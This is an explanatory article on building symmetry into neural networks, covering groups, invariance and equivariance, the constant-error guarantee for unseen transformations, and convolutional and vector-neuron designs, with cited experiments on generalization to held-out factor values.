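# Built-in symmetry in neural networks and generalization to unseen factor values

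## What are a factor, a symmetry and an unseen value?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned on examples during training until the outputs are right. Ordinarily, a network has to learn from examples that a cup in the left corner of a photograph and the same cup in the right corner are both cups. A designer can instead build in this symmetry by arranging the network's arithmetic so that shifting the input changes the output in a way known before training. Convolution, the standard operation of image-recognition networks, does this for shifts, and researchers have built networks that do it for rotations, changes of scale and reorderings of a list. The field that studies these designs is called geometric deep learning. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) gives an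 example from chemistry, where a molecule's predicted properties should not depend on its orientation.

Researchers build symmetry into neural networks to help them generalize, meaning behave correctly on inputs that training did not include. If what a network learns about cups at some positions carries over to all other positions, the training data doesn't need to show cups at every position. Whether it carries over depends on what varies between inputs and which variants the training data left out.

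### Factors of variation and held-out data

A factor of variation is a property of an input that can change independently of the others, such as position, angle, size, colour or shape. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a set of 737,280 artificial images of white figures, one for every combination of 3 shapes (square, ellipse, heart), 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Adding a sixth factor with ten values would raise the total to more than seven million, and a photograph of a street has far more than six factors. Real training sets therefore leave out most combinations.

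In an artificial dataset, the researcher decides exactly what to leave out. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, used such datasets to test diffusion models, networks that produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The network receives a value, such as a radius, and has to draw the matching figure. To test size, they trained it on circles with the 16 whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. Requesting a radius of 12.5 then tests interpolation, to an unseen value inside the training range, while requesting 25 tests extrapolation, to an unseen value outside it.

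The remaining kind of test combines familiar values in new ways. Suppose training includes red squares, blue squares and red circles, and the test asks for a blue circle. Blue and circles have both occurred in training, but never together. The blue circle is a held-out combination, and the test is one of composition. Every value must occur somewhere in training, but a random selection of combinations can easily miss one. Sethi and colleagues therefore added a combination for every missing value, since otherwise they would have been testing an unseen value rather than just an unseen combination. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, had used the same division into composition, interpolation and extrapolation in an earlier benchmark.

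The tests differ a good deal in difficulty. A circle counted as correct when its overlap with the requested one (shared area divided by combined area) was at least 0.90. The basic network of Sethi and colleagues succeeded every time on trained radii, 96.8% of the time on radii between them, and 51.5% of the time beyond the trained range, where it stopped succeeding a few pixels past the largest trained circle. For held-out combinations, success depended almost entirely on how many other combinations training contained. The networks drew the right shape for only 12.9% of the requests for missing pairings of position and shape when training contained about a quarter of the pairings, and for all of them when it contained three quarters.

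"Inside" and "beyond" only make sense for a factor whose values have an order. No agreed shape lies halfway between a square and a heart, so for shape a researcher can only hold out combinations with other factors or omit a shape altogether. Angle is ordered but circular. Sethi and colleagues trained on arrows at every whole degree from 45° to 315° and counted the rest as extrapolation, but 0° has trained angles 45° away on both sides, so the untrained range is a gap between trained angles. Whether a network can use this depends partly on how the angle is encoded. These networks took the angle as a sine and a cosine, which places 359° and 1° close together even though they are far apart as plain numbers.

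### Groups, actions and orbits

The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* defines a symmetry of a learning problem as an invertible transformation of the inputs that leaves the correct label unchanged. For example, rotation is a symmetry of naming objects if every object keeps its name however it is turned, as a cup does when turned on its side. Anyone can rotate a picture by a quarter turn without knowing what it shows, because the rotation is a rule about where each pixel goes.

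Such transformations come in families, and the mathematical word for a suitable family is a *group*: a set of transformations that contains the identity (the transformation that does nothing), in which doing one member after another always amounts to some member of the set, and in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. The four turns by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. Two turns of 90° make the turn of 180°, and the turn of 270° undoes the turn of 90°, because together they come to a full circle. The rotations by at most 45° in either direction do not form a group, since 30° followed by another 30° is 60°, which is not in the set. (The formal definition also requires that the bracketing of three successive steps makes no difference, which is automatic for transformations. Their order can make a difference, as it does for rotations in three dimensions.)

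An *action* is the rule for what each transformation in a group does to a particular kind of thing. If x is an input and g is a transformation, gx is the result of applying g to x. The identity must leave x unchanged, and applying h and then g must give the same result as applying the single transformation gh. One group can have many actions. For example, a quarter turn moves the pixels of an image around the grid, changes an arrow with coordinates (u, v) into the arrow (−v, u), and leaves the word "cup" unchanged. The definition of equivariance depends on the distinction between a group and its actions.

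The *orbit* of x is the set of all versions gx that the transformations g in the group produce. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein give the example of the Mona Lisa, whose orbit under quarter turns consists of four pictures, one upright, one upside down and two on their sides.

Changing a factor's value can itself be such a transformation. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) describes a small grid world in which an object moves up, down, left and right and changes colour in steps around a circle of hues. Each kind of step changes one property and leaves the others alone. An object that steps over the edge reappears on the opposite side. Without this wraparound, a step to the right would be undefined at the right-hand edge, and the moves would not form a group acting on that world. A factor is only a property with a list of values, so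 getting a symmetry from it also requires a group and an explicit rule for how the group acts.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be the function that a network computes, so that f(x) is its output for the input x. The function is *invariant* under a group if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every input x and every g in the group. Transforming the input leaves the output as it was. The function is *equivariant* if

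f(gx) = r(g)f(x)

again for every x and every g. Here r(g) stands for what the transformation g does to outputs, that is, for the group's action on the output side. In words, transforming the input first and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first and then transforming the output. If r(g) does nothing, whatever g is, the second equation turns into the first, so invariance is a special case of equivariance. Usage varies somewhat. Esteves (2020), in *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, notes that some authors reserve "equivariant" for cases where the group acts in the same way on inputs and outputs, and write "covariant" for the rest.

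A small example is an image of two by two pixels, with brightness values 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. We can rotate it anticlockwise in quarter turns. Two functions take this image as input. The first is a classifier that determines whether the darkest pixel (1) and the brightest (4) are diagonally opposite. The second predicts the direction from the centre of the image to the brightest pixel, in degrees anticlockwise from due right.

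| Turn g | Image gx (top row / bottom row) | Classifier | Arrow direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 2 / 3 4 | yes | 315° |
| 90° | 2 4 / 1 3 | yes | 45° |
| 180° | 4 3 / 2 1 | yes | 135° |
| 270° | 3 1 / 4 2 | yes | 225° |

The second column is the orbit of the image, and a fifth row would only repeat the first. The classifier is invariant because it gives the same answer in every row. The arrow predictor is equivariant because each quarter turn of the image adds 90° to its output (315° plus 90° is 405°, which is the same direction as 45°), so r(g) is "add the angle of g". Undoing the turn on each output makes the arrow column invariant, since subtracting 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° from the four rows in order gives 315° every time. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) uses the same step to reduce equivariant problems to invariant ones.

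A little counting gives an idea of how much the equations demand. Four distinct values fit into four pixels in 24 ways, and quarter turns sort these 24 images into six orbits of four. A classifier without any constraint has 24 separate answers to get right. An invariant one has six, one for each orbit. The equivariant arrow predictor also has six, because once it has a direction for one image in an orbit the equation supplies the other three. (The values have to be distinct for this count. The image 1 2 / 2 1 comes back to itself after a half turn, and its orbit has only two members.)

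Whether a task calls for invariance or equivariance depends on its output. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* lists object classification as an invariant problem. It lists image segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, and the detection of oriented landmarks as equivariant problems. Drawing an arrow at a requested angle also fits the second equation, but now the number is the input and the picture is the output, so adding 30° to the requested angle should rotate the picture by 30°.

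### Why training data leave the unseen case open

Ordinary training doesn't enforce either equation. It compares the network's outputs with the correct answers on the training examples and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. Two functions that agree on all the examples therefore score the same, however much they disagree elsewhere.

Such a pair is easy to write down for the arrows. The first function draws the arrow at the requested angle. The second does the same for angles from 45° to 315°, but for any other request it draws the arrow at the nearer end of that range, so a request for 10° produces an arrow at 45°. The two functions are identical on every trained angle, so both have zero training error, but at 10° their outputs differ by 35°. Infinitely many other functions also have zero training error, since one can add to the first function any error that is zero on the trained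 angles.

Real networks scatter in this way. Sethi and colleagues trained ten networks on the arrows with identical data and schedules, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. All ten scored 100% on the trained angles and on the half-degrees between them, so these scores gave no way to tell which networks would fail elsewhere. On the angles from 316° through 0° to 44°, the average error was under 2° for four networks, 8° to 15° for three, and more than 40° for the other three. The failures were concentrated around 0°, the angle farthest from the training range. In a separate comparison, the team increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images from the same range, and accuracy outside that range changed by no more than the noise.

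The problem predates diffusion models and can occur without a neural network. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Their simplest example was a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two days. But the first epidemic has about 30% of the population infected at its peak, and the second has under 5%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to data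 generated from that same model, so a wrong model cannot explain why two of their fits had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what determines a trained network's outputs on unseen inputs. The study used 270 small Transformers (the architecture behind today's language models), trained to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training string equally well. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other accepts it only if the brackets also nest properly. The rules disagree on strings such as ")(", and training contained none of these. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the rules disagree, most networks followed one rule or the other. Single-layer networks never learned the nesting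 rule, while those with two or three layers could follow either rule, depending on the random seed and on settings such as weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. A few single-layer networks went by the first bracket alone, although that rule would have failed on half of the strings they had correctly learned to reject.

The number of layers, a penalty term and a random seed can each determine a network's output on an unseen case, though nobody chose them for that purpose. Building f(gx) = r(g)f(x) into a network is also an assumption, but the designer makes it deliberately and can state it in one line. It also has to come from outside the data. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* points out that for any two inputs with the same label, the transformation that swaps them and leaves every other input unchanged is a symmetry of the problem. Someone who knew all such symmetries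 would need only one labelled example per class and would have almost nothing left to learn. In practice, people know only a few symmetries in advance, such as shifts and rotations. The remaining questions are which assumptions are enough to determine the output on an unseen case, and for which factors people know enough to make them.

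## What does an equivariant model guarantee for transformations it never saw?

An equivariant model's output for one input determines its outputs for all transformed versions of that input (the input's orbit). Under two further assumptions, a one-line proof shows that the model's error is the same at every angle. Equivariance alone does not make the outputs correct. For example, a function that outputs "cup" for every picture is invariant but wrong for most pictures.

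### The proof

Write y(x) for the correct output on the input x, and L(a, b) for the error when the model outputs a and the correct output is b. The assumptions, for every x, a and b and every g in the group, are:

- The model is equivariant: f(gx) = r(g)f(x).
- The task has the same symmetry: y(gx) = r(g)y(x).
- Transforming both the output and the correct answer leaves the error measure unchanged: L(r(g)a, r(g)b) = L(a, b).

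The error on a transformed input is then

L(f(gx), y(gx)) = L(r(g)f(x), r(g)y(x)) = L(f(x), y(x)).

The first equality follows from the symmetry of the model and the task, and the second follows from the error measure. For example, suppose the correct arrow for an image points to 315° and the model outputs 325°. After a quarter turn, the correct arrow points to 45° and the model outputs 55°, so the error is still 10°.

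Since the equality holds for each input separately, it also holds for any average over a test set. Suppose an invariant classifier names the object correctly in 900 of 1,000 upright photographs, and rotating a photograph never changes the right name. If we rotate all of them by 37°, the classifier's outputs stay the same, so the same 900 are right and the same 100 are wrong. Its accuracy is exactly 90% at every angle, even if training included only upright photographs. (On a pixel grid, a rotation by 37° has to blend neighbouring pixels, so image networks satisfy the model equation only approximately at such angles.)

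Point clouds, which describe an object by the coordinates of points on its surface, don't have the pixel problem. *Vector Neurons* (Deng, Litany and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers on point clouds from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 classes. During training, the objects were turned only about the vertical axis. An ordinary network classified 90.3% of new objects correctly when they were turned in this way, and 33.8% when they could have any orientation. The equivariant version of the same network classified 89.5% correctly in both tests.

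The proof doesn't assume that the network is trained, so an equivariant network with random parameters also has the same error at every angle, though usually a large one. Statisticians use the same argument for estimators. A lemma in *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) states that an invariant estimator has the same expected error for all parameter values on one orbit.

### What fails without each assumption

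The guarantee covers a test transformation only if the model equation holds for it, and many networks satisfy that equation only for a finite group. *Equivariant Visual-Tactile Diffusion Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot controller that is exactly equivariant only for a finite group chosen in advance, for example eight rotations in steps of 45°. With that choice, the guarantee doesn't cover a rotation of 20°.

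A model that is equivariant to a few transformations is also equivariant to every combination of them. If the equation holds for g and for h, then f(ghx) = r(g)f(hx) = r(g)r(h)f(x), so it holds for gh too. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) gives an example with six symmetries, each its own inverse, that combine into 2⁶ = 64 transformations. If the equation holds for the six, it holds for all 64.

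If a model is only approximately equivariant, the guarantee weakens to a bound. When the error is an ordinary distance that the group preserves, the errors at x and gx differ by at most the equivariance error, which is the distance between f(gx) and r(g)f(x). *EquiVLA* (2026) reports that symmetric components in a robot controller built on a large pretrained model reduced the average equivariance error over eight rotations from 7.754 to 0.284. Small equivariance errors can also add up when a model predicts many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions. In Wang's analysis, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps if the system is chaotic and levels off if nearby states converge.

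A model can have constant error on one task without being equivariant. For example, an arrow predictor that is 10° too high on upright images and 10° too low after a quarter turn is always off by 10°. Wang proved that a non-equivariant model can't have constant error on every symmetric task, provided that no transformation except the identity leaves an input unchanged. Take a symmetric task whose correct answer at x is f(x). The model's error at x is zero, so constant error requires it to be zero at gx as well, which means that f(gx) = r(g)f(x). On such a task, the arrow predictor's error changes from 0° on the upright image to 20° after the turn.

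The task may also lack the symmetry built into the model. A 6 becomes a 9 after a half turn, but an invariant classifier has to give both the same label, so if it labels a 6 correctly, it mislabels the same image upside down. When Wang broke the symmetry of a simulated world, the equivariant model's error rose with the size of the break. The data need not contain all orientations equally often, though. Beck and Ochs (2025) point out in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* that the task's symmetry only has to hold for inputs that can occur, and a filled cup, for instance, never occurs upside down.

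A related mistake is to test a transformation other than the one in the equation. The proof in *Equivariant Visual-Tactile Diffusion Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* assumes that the robot, the objects, the wrist camera and the touch sensor all turn together, and that background and lighting do not affect what the sensors record. If the lamp stays fixed while these turn, the shadows fall differently across the objects, and the new image is not in the orbit of the old one.

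The guarantee also assumes that the transformation doesn't change the error measure, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a network predicts the force on an atom and is wrong by one unit along the x-axis. The absolute errors in the three coordinates are 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33. If we rotate the molecule by 45° about the z-axis, the same physical mistake gives absolute errors of 0.71, 0.71 and 0, which average 0.47. The squared errors average 0.33 both times. *On the design space between molecular mechanics and machine learning force fields* (2024) calls it alarming that researchers widely use absolute error to train and evaluate such networks. Classification doesn't have this problem when the transformations leave the labels unchanged, because every error measure then meets the assumption.

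### New objects are new orbits

The guarantee covers every pairing of an object with a transformation in the group. If an exactly rotation-invariant network recognises the heart in *dSprites* at one of its 40 orientations, it also recognises the heart at the other 39. This follows without any further assumption, so those 39 combinations of shape and orientation can be held out of training.

Rotation symmetry does not guarantee correct answers on a shape that training left out, since no rotation turns a square into a heart. In the earlier example of 24 small images in six orbits of four, an invariant classifier that is right on one image from each of three orbits is right on all 12 images in those orbits, but it may be wrong on the other 12. Being right on three images from the same orbit guarantees only the four images in that orbit. Within each remaining orbit the error is unknown but constant,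 so a classifier that mistakes an unfamiliar vase for a cup at one angle makes the same mistake at every angle.

Accuracy on new objects has to be estimated with ordinary statistics. If the 1,000 photographs were a random sample that the classifier had not trained on, 90% is an estimate of its accuracy on further photographs from the same source, and invariance extends that estimate to every angle. Beck and Ochs proved more generally that the expected error of an equivariant model equals its expected error on one representative of each orbit, regardless of which orientations are common in the data.

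Beck and Ochs also gave an upper limit on the expected error, a much weaker guarantee than the exact result for new angles. The limit exceeds the training error by a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the margin takes about four times as many. Equivariance makes the margin smaller, but it can remain large. For rotated handwritten digits, the limit was an error rate of 50.5%, and the measured rate was 21.9%. For rotated and shifted photographs from CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes, the limit was 133%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The equivariant network got 94.5% of those test images wrong. Beck and Ochs trained the networks to make the limit small, which does not give the best accuracy.

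### Training on a quarter of the orientations

In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) tested the guarantee on world models, which are networks that predict an environment's next state from its current state and an action. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent, and a predictor computes the next latent. In the equivariant version, rotating the scene rotates the latent without changing any lengths.

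Wang measured relative error by summing the squared distances between the predicted and true next latents over the test set, then dividing by the sum of the squared distances the latents actually moved. Predicting no change gives an error of 1. Rotation changes neither distance, so this measure satisfies the third assumption.

Wang compared an equivariant model with an ordinary network on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a block across a flat surface, and on artificial three-dimensional point clouds. The ordinary network had 4.5 times as many parameters as the equivariant model in PushT and 7.4 times as many on the point clouds. The training data covered orientations from 0° to 90°. Wang then rotated held-out examples into other orientations and divided each model's error in the worst unseen group by its error in the trained range. Over five runs, the ordinary network's median ratio was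 12.7 in PushT and 17.2 on the point clouds, while the equivariant model's ratio was 1.00 in every run.

The baseline received no rotated copies of its training examples. That matters because in a separate test such copies closed most of the gap when they covered all rotations. The PushT baseline was also poor even on the trained orientations, with a relative error of 1.14 in the one run that Wang lists in detail. A variant that predicted the simulator's full state is a fairer comparison, since both networks started with small errors. In that variant, the baseline's error rose about 16-fold, from 0.017 to 0.27, while the equivariant model's stayed at 0.0105.

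Wang split the PushT error into parts and found that the baseline still predicted the pusher's position well at unseen orientations, with an error of 0.089, but its error for the block's direction rose from 0.77 to 2.33. The pusher's motion is nearly linear in the command, and a nearly linear rule extrapolates well. A model has to learn how the block turns at each orientation unless something relates the orientations to each other.

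Wang treats the ratio of 1.00 as a check on the code, because the proof guarantees that value and any other would mean a bug. The informative measurements are those that could have come out differently, such as the baseline's failure or the finding that, away from the walls, the physics of PushT is symmetric to within 0.00002 pixels.

Wang tested the networks on real data from DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings, using 1,240 single steps from 40 recordings. The networks received the logged position and orientation of the arm's end, without camera images. The arm points almost straight down in most of the recordings, so the data naturally cover only a narrow range of orientations. The two networks did about equally well on unrotated test data, with relative errors of 0.003 (equivariant) and 0.004 (baseline). When Wang rotated the test data about the vertical axis, the baseline's average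 error was 7.4 times as large as on unrotated data, and for arbitrary rotations in space it was 11.4 times as large. The equivariant model's error was unchanged in both cases (a ratio of 1.000). Wang rotated the logged data mathematically, without running a robot in the rotated orientations, so the result concerns the geometry of the arm's movement.

These experiments are all laptop-scale, on networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters, and Wang makes no claim about larger ones. The artificial 3D world also favors the equivariant model, because Wang built the world's dynamics from the same kind of equivariant operations that the network uses.

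### Constant error can be large

Wang's main caution is that a model can have the same error on trained and unseen transformations and still be inaccurate. In one 3D experiment, the equivariant model trained on 512 examples had a relative error of 0.43 both in the trained range and under arbitrary rotation. This is better than predicting no change, but far from solving the task. With 16 training examples, the model was nearly useless, with an error of 0.94 in both cases.

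The baseline did better than that on the orientations it had trained on, with an error of 0.22 after 512 examples, but its error under arbitrary rotation was 3.15. In this experiment, the baseline was therefore the better choice for inputs limited to the trained orientations. Deng and colleagues saw the same trade-off with a simpler network called PointNet. Its equivariant version scored 77.5% whether the test objects were rotated only about the vertical axis or in any direction. The ordinary version scored 85.9% on vertical-axis rotations and 19.6% on arbitrary ones.

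A symmetry check also does not show which of two models is more accurate. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) compares two deliberately altered models of the energy and forces in a cluster of atoms. The model that kept rotational symmetry exactly had an average energy error of 0.089. The other broke the symmetry because its forces no longer rotated with the cluster, but its average energy error was only 0.024.

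### From predicting to acting

A robot uses a world model to choose actions, and its choices affect what it sees next. Wang extended the guarantee to this loop. The planner in these experiments draws random sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, and gives better scores to those that end nearer the goal. If we rotate the scene and the goal together, each rotated sequence gets the same score as the original. A planner that treats all directions alike therefore picks the rotated action. If the world is symmetric too, that action leads to the rotated next state, and the same argument applies to the next choice. The whole path is then a rotated copy of the original, with the same final error.

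Wang's original planner did not treat all directions alike. It limited the horizontal and vertical parts of each push to 1 separately, so the allowed pushes formed a square. The planner allowed a diagonal push of (1, 1), which has length 1.41, but not the same push rotated by 45°, which is (0, 1.41). Wang replaced the square with a disk and made the search equally wide in all directions. An exact comparison also required rotating the random draws with the scene.

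With this planner, Wang ran 48 PushT tasks at a trained orientation and again at unseen ones. The equivariant model left the block 7.28° from its target angle on average at every orientation, and no task's error changed by more than 0.00005°. The baseline's error grew by 3.68° on average (95% confidence interval 1.49° to 6.02°), or about 18%, much less than the sixteenfold rise in its prediction error. With the original planner, the system as a whole was not equivariant, even though the model still was exactly equivariant. The equivariant model's error changed by as much as 34° on single tasks, though the average change was indistinguishable from zero.

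The guarantee also requires the environment to have the same symmetry as the model. In PushT, it no longer holds once the block touches a wall, because quarter turns are the only rotations that leave the square arena unchanged. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose input contains its own position and the goal's, but not an obstacle's. If both positions are rotated by a quarter turn, the model rotates its action too, and the robot can hit the obstacle.

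When a robot learns by trial and error, such a local exception can also cause errors in states where the symmetry holds, because the robot judges each action partly by the estimated value of the states that follow. Chang and colleagues proved that if wrongly assuming the symmetry causes an error of at most δ in a single update, the resulting values can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to the next step's value. At the common setting γ = 0.99, that is 100δ.

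## How are translation and rotation built into a network?

The guarantee requires a network that satisfies f(gx) = r(g)f(x), and designers usually build one by making each layer equivariant. A layer is one step of the network's computation, which turns one list of numbers (called features) into another. If two layers a and b are each equivariant, then b(a(gx)) = b(r₁(g)a(x)) = r₂(g)b(a(x)), so applying a and then b is also equivariant. The same holds for any number of layers.

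### Convolution

Take a signal of four numbers arranged in a circle, so that the last is next to the first, and a filter consisting of the two weights (1, −1). Convolution places the filter at each position in turn, multiplies the numbers there by the weights and adds the products. The output at position i is

yᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁.

The signal (5, 2, 0, 1) gives the output (3, 2, −1, −4). If we shift the signal one place to the right, it becomes (1, 5, 2, 0), and the output becomes (−4, 3, 2, −1), which is the old output shifted the same way. This works for any signal because, after the shift, position i holds xᵢ₋₁ and the next position holds xᵢ, so the new output at i is xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ, which is yᵢ₋₁.

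The proof relies on weight sharing, which means using the same two weights at every position. An unconstrained layer from four numbers to four numbers has 16 weights, one for each pair of input and output positions. Shift equivariance requires the weight from input j to output i to equal the weight from input j + 1 to output i + 1. Four weights, which form a filter (here 1, −1, 0, 0), then determine the other twelve. So every shift-equivariant layer that computes only weighted sums is a convolution. Esteves presents a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that extends this result to many other groups. He also traces convolutional networks back to Kunihiko Fukushima.

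A stack of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so networks put other operations between them. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It applies the same rule to each position separately, so it commutes with shifts, meaning that shifting before or after ReLU gives the same result. For example, ReLU turns (3, 2, −1, −4) into (3, 2, 0, 0). If the input is first shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front, ReLU turns (−4, 3, 2, −1) into (0, 3, 2, 0), which is the first output shifted the same way.

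Pooling then combines the numbers at all positions into one, for instance by taking their maximum or sum. Neither depends on the order of the numbers being combined, so pooling turns an equivariant list into an invariant number. The maximum is 3 for both versions of the signal. Without ReLU, the sum would be zero for every signal, because the filter adds each number once and subtracts it once. With ReLU, the sum is 5 for (5, 2, 0, 1) and 6 for (5, 0, 2, 1), so it still depends on how the signal's numbers are arranged, but not on where the arrangement starts.

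Image networks do the same in two dimensions with many filters, each of which produces its own map of outputs. (Real images have borders, and many networks keep only every second position, so their shift equivariance is not exact.)

### Group convolution for quarter turns

An ordinary filter has no such property for rotations. The filter (1, −1), laid horizontally on a picture that is bright on the left and dark on the right, gives a positive output at the edge between the two. After an anticlockwise quarter turn, the picture is bright at the bottom and dark at the top. Horizontal neighbours are now equal, so the filter gives zero everywhere.

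*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) solves this by applying every filter in all four orientations, so each filter produces four maps. One of the rotated copies has 1 at the bottom and −1 at the top, and it gives the same output on the turned picture as the original filter gives on the original picture. When the picture makes a quarter turn, each map turns with it and takes the place of the next map in the cycle of four.

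To write this as a formula, let g be any combination of a quarter turn and a shift, x(p) the brightness of the picture at pixel p, and w the filter. The first layer computes

F(g) = Σ x(p) w(g⁻¹p), summed over all pixels p.

Here w(g⁻¹p) is the weight that lies on pixel p after g has turned and shifted the filter. The result has one number for each g, meaning one for each position and rotation. Later layers take these features as input, so their filters need a weight for each position and rotation too:

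F′(g) = Σ F(h) w′(g⁻¹h), summed over all combinations h.

The expression g⁻¹h describes h relative to g. A second-layer filter can therefore respond to two edges that meet at a right angle, whatever the corner's position or orientation.

The equivariance proof follows the one for the circular signal. If u transforms the picture, the brightness at p becomes x(u⁻¹p), and the first layer's output at g becomes

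Σ x(u⁻¹p) w(g⁻¹p) = Σ x(q) w(g⁻¹uq) = F(u⁻¹g).

The first step renames p as uq, which only changes the order of the sum because u sends no two pixels to the same position. The second step relies on g⁻¹u being the inverse of u⁻¹g. The transformed picture therefore has the same features as the original, moved to new positions and rotations. Replacing the pixel p with h proves the same for later layers. ReLU again treats each number separately, so it preserves this property. Taking the maximum over the four rotations at each position leaves one map that rotates with the picture, and pooling that map over positions gives an invariant output.

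Cohen and Welling tested the method on rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 handwritten digits turned by random angles, using 10,000 of them for training. An ordinary seven-layer convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits, and the best earlier method misclassified 3.98%. The group-convolutional version, with about as many parameters as the ordinary network, misclassified 2.28%. A variant that took the maximum over rotations after every layer misclassified 3.21%. Taking the maximum this early discards the directions of edges, so later layers can't detect whether two edges meet at a right angle. Since the training digits already had random orientations, these results show that the network made better use of the same examples, but they don't measure its accuracy on unseen angles.

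The method needs more computation and memory. The ordinary network had 20 maps per layer and filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so a typical layer had 20 × 20 × 9 = 3,600 weights and needed 3,600 multiplications per pixel. Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to 10 and applied each in four orientations, which produced 40 maps. A typical layer still had 10 × 40 × 9 = 3,600 weights, but it needed 14,400 multiplications per pixel and had twice as many maps to store. Rotating the filters takes almost no computation, since a quarter turn only rearranges their weights.

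For a fixed number of filters, the feature maps grow in proportion to the size of the group. In the plane, a designer can choose finer rotation steps and accept the larger feature maps. In three dimensions there are far fewer options, as Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) explain in their tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*. Apart from groups built around one main axis, the only finite groups of 3D rotations are those of the regular solids. The largest of these is the icosahedron's, with 60 rotations, and any finer selection is not a group.

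### Vector features for arbitrary rotations

In the point-cloud classifiers of Deng, Litany and colleagues, each channel of a feature is a vector with three coordinates, rather than a single number as in an ordinary network. Rotating the input rotates all of these vectors in the same way, so the network does not need to list rotations. Its layers may add whole vectors with any weights, but they may not treat a vector's coordinates differently from one another.

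A two-dimensional example with two channels, a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1), shows why this is enough. Suppose the layer computes 3a + 2b, which is (6, 2). A quarter turn changes the channels into (0, 2) and (−1, 0), and the layer's output becomes (−2, 6). That is exactly (6, 2) after a quarter turn. In general, write the channels as the rows of a table V, the weights as a matrix W and the rotation as a matrix R. Then

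W(VR) = (WV)R,

because the bracketing of a matrix product makes no difference. The equation holds for every rotation, including a turn of 20° about a slanted axis.

Some standard components don't work on vectors that must rotate with the input. Ordinary layers add a constant to each output, but a constant vector would point the same way however the input turned. Applying ReLU to each coordinate also fails, as Lippmann and Hamprecht show with the vector (1, 1). ReLU leaves this vector unchanged, but after a half turn it is (−1, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0) instead of the required (−1, −1).

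Deng, Litany and colleagues replaced ReLU with an operation that uses a direction computed from the input. The layer computes two vectors, q and k, as weighted sums of its vector channels, so both rotate with the input. If the angle between them is at most 90°, the output is q. Otherwise, the output is q minus its component along k. Rotation doesn't change the angle, so the same case applies at every orientation. For an invariant output such as a class label, the network can use the lengths and inner products of its vectors, which rotation leaves unchanged. Subtracting the centre of the point cloud at the start removes the effect of shifts.

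These simple layers can't compute a torque, because torque is a cross product. Doubling the length of all input vectors doubles the layers' output vectors but makes a cross product four times as large. Wang measured the effect of this limit in a simulation where objects twist one another. On the trained orientations, the equivariant model had a relative error of 0.30, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary network, but the ordinary network's error rose about twelvefold on other orientations. Adding cross products to the equivariant model reduced its error, in one run from 0.33 to 0.23, and kept the symmetry exact.

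Richer designs, known as tensor field networks, also carry features with five, seven or more components, which describe finer directional patterns. They multiply features using fixed coefficients that make the product rotate correctly. Lippmann and Hamprecht say this is probably the most widely used approach to exact 3D rotation equivariance. But computing all the products in the straightforward way takes time proportional to L⁶, where L is the highest degree of pattern, so doubling L makes it 64 times slower. A newer method reduces this to L³. The simpler vector layers are still used, for example in *REVNET* (2026), which fills in the missing parts of point clouds.

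*Equivalence Between SE(3) Equivariant Networks via Steerable Kernels and Group Convolution* (Poulenard, Ovsjanikov and Guibas, 2022) shows in detail how to convert between group convolution and tensor features, which look like separate methods. A group-convolutional feature has a value for every rotation, and the corresponding tensor feature gives the strengths of the basic patterns that add up to those values, much as a sound can be written as a sum of pure tones.

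### Why training cannot break the symmetry

Training changes the weights but preserves the symmetry, even if all the training images are upright, because the proofs above hold for any weight values. Convolution with any filter, such as (1, −1) or (0.3, 7), is shift-equivariant, and a vector layer is equivariant for any matrix W. If a photograph of a cup in the left corner changes a filter during training, the network applies the changed filter in the right corner too.

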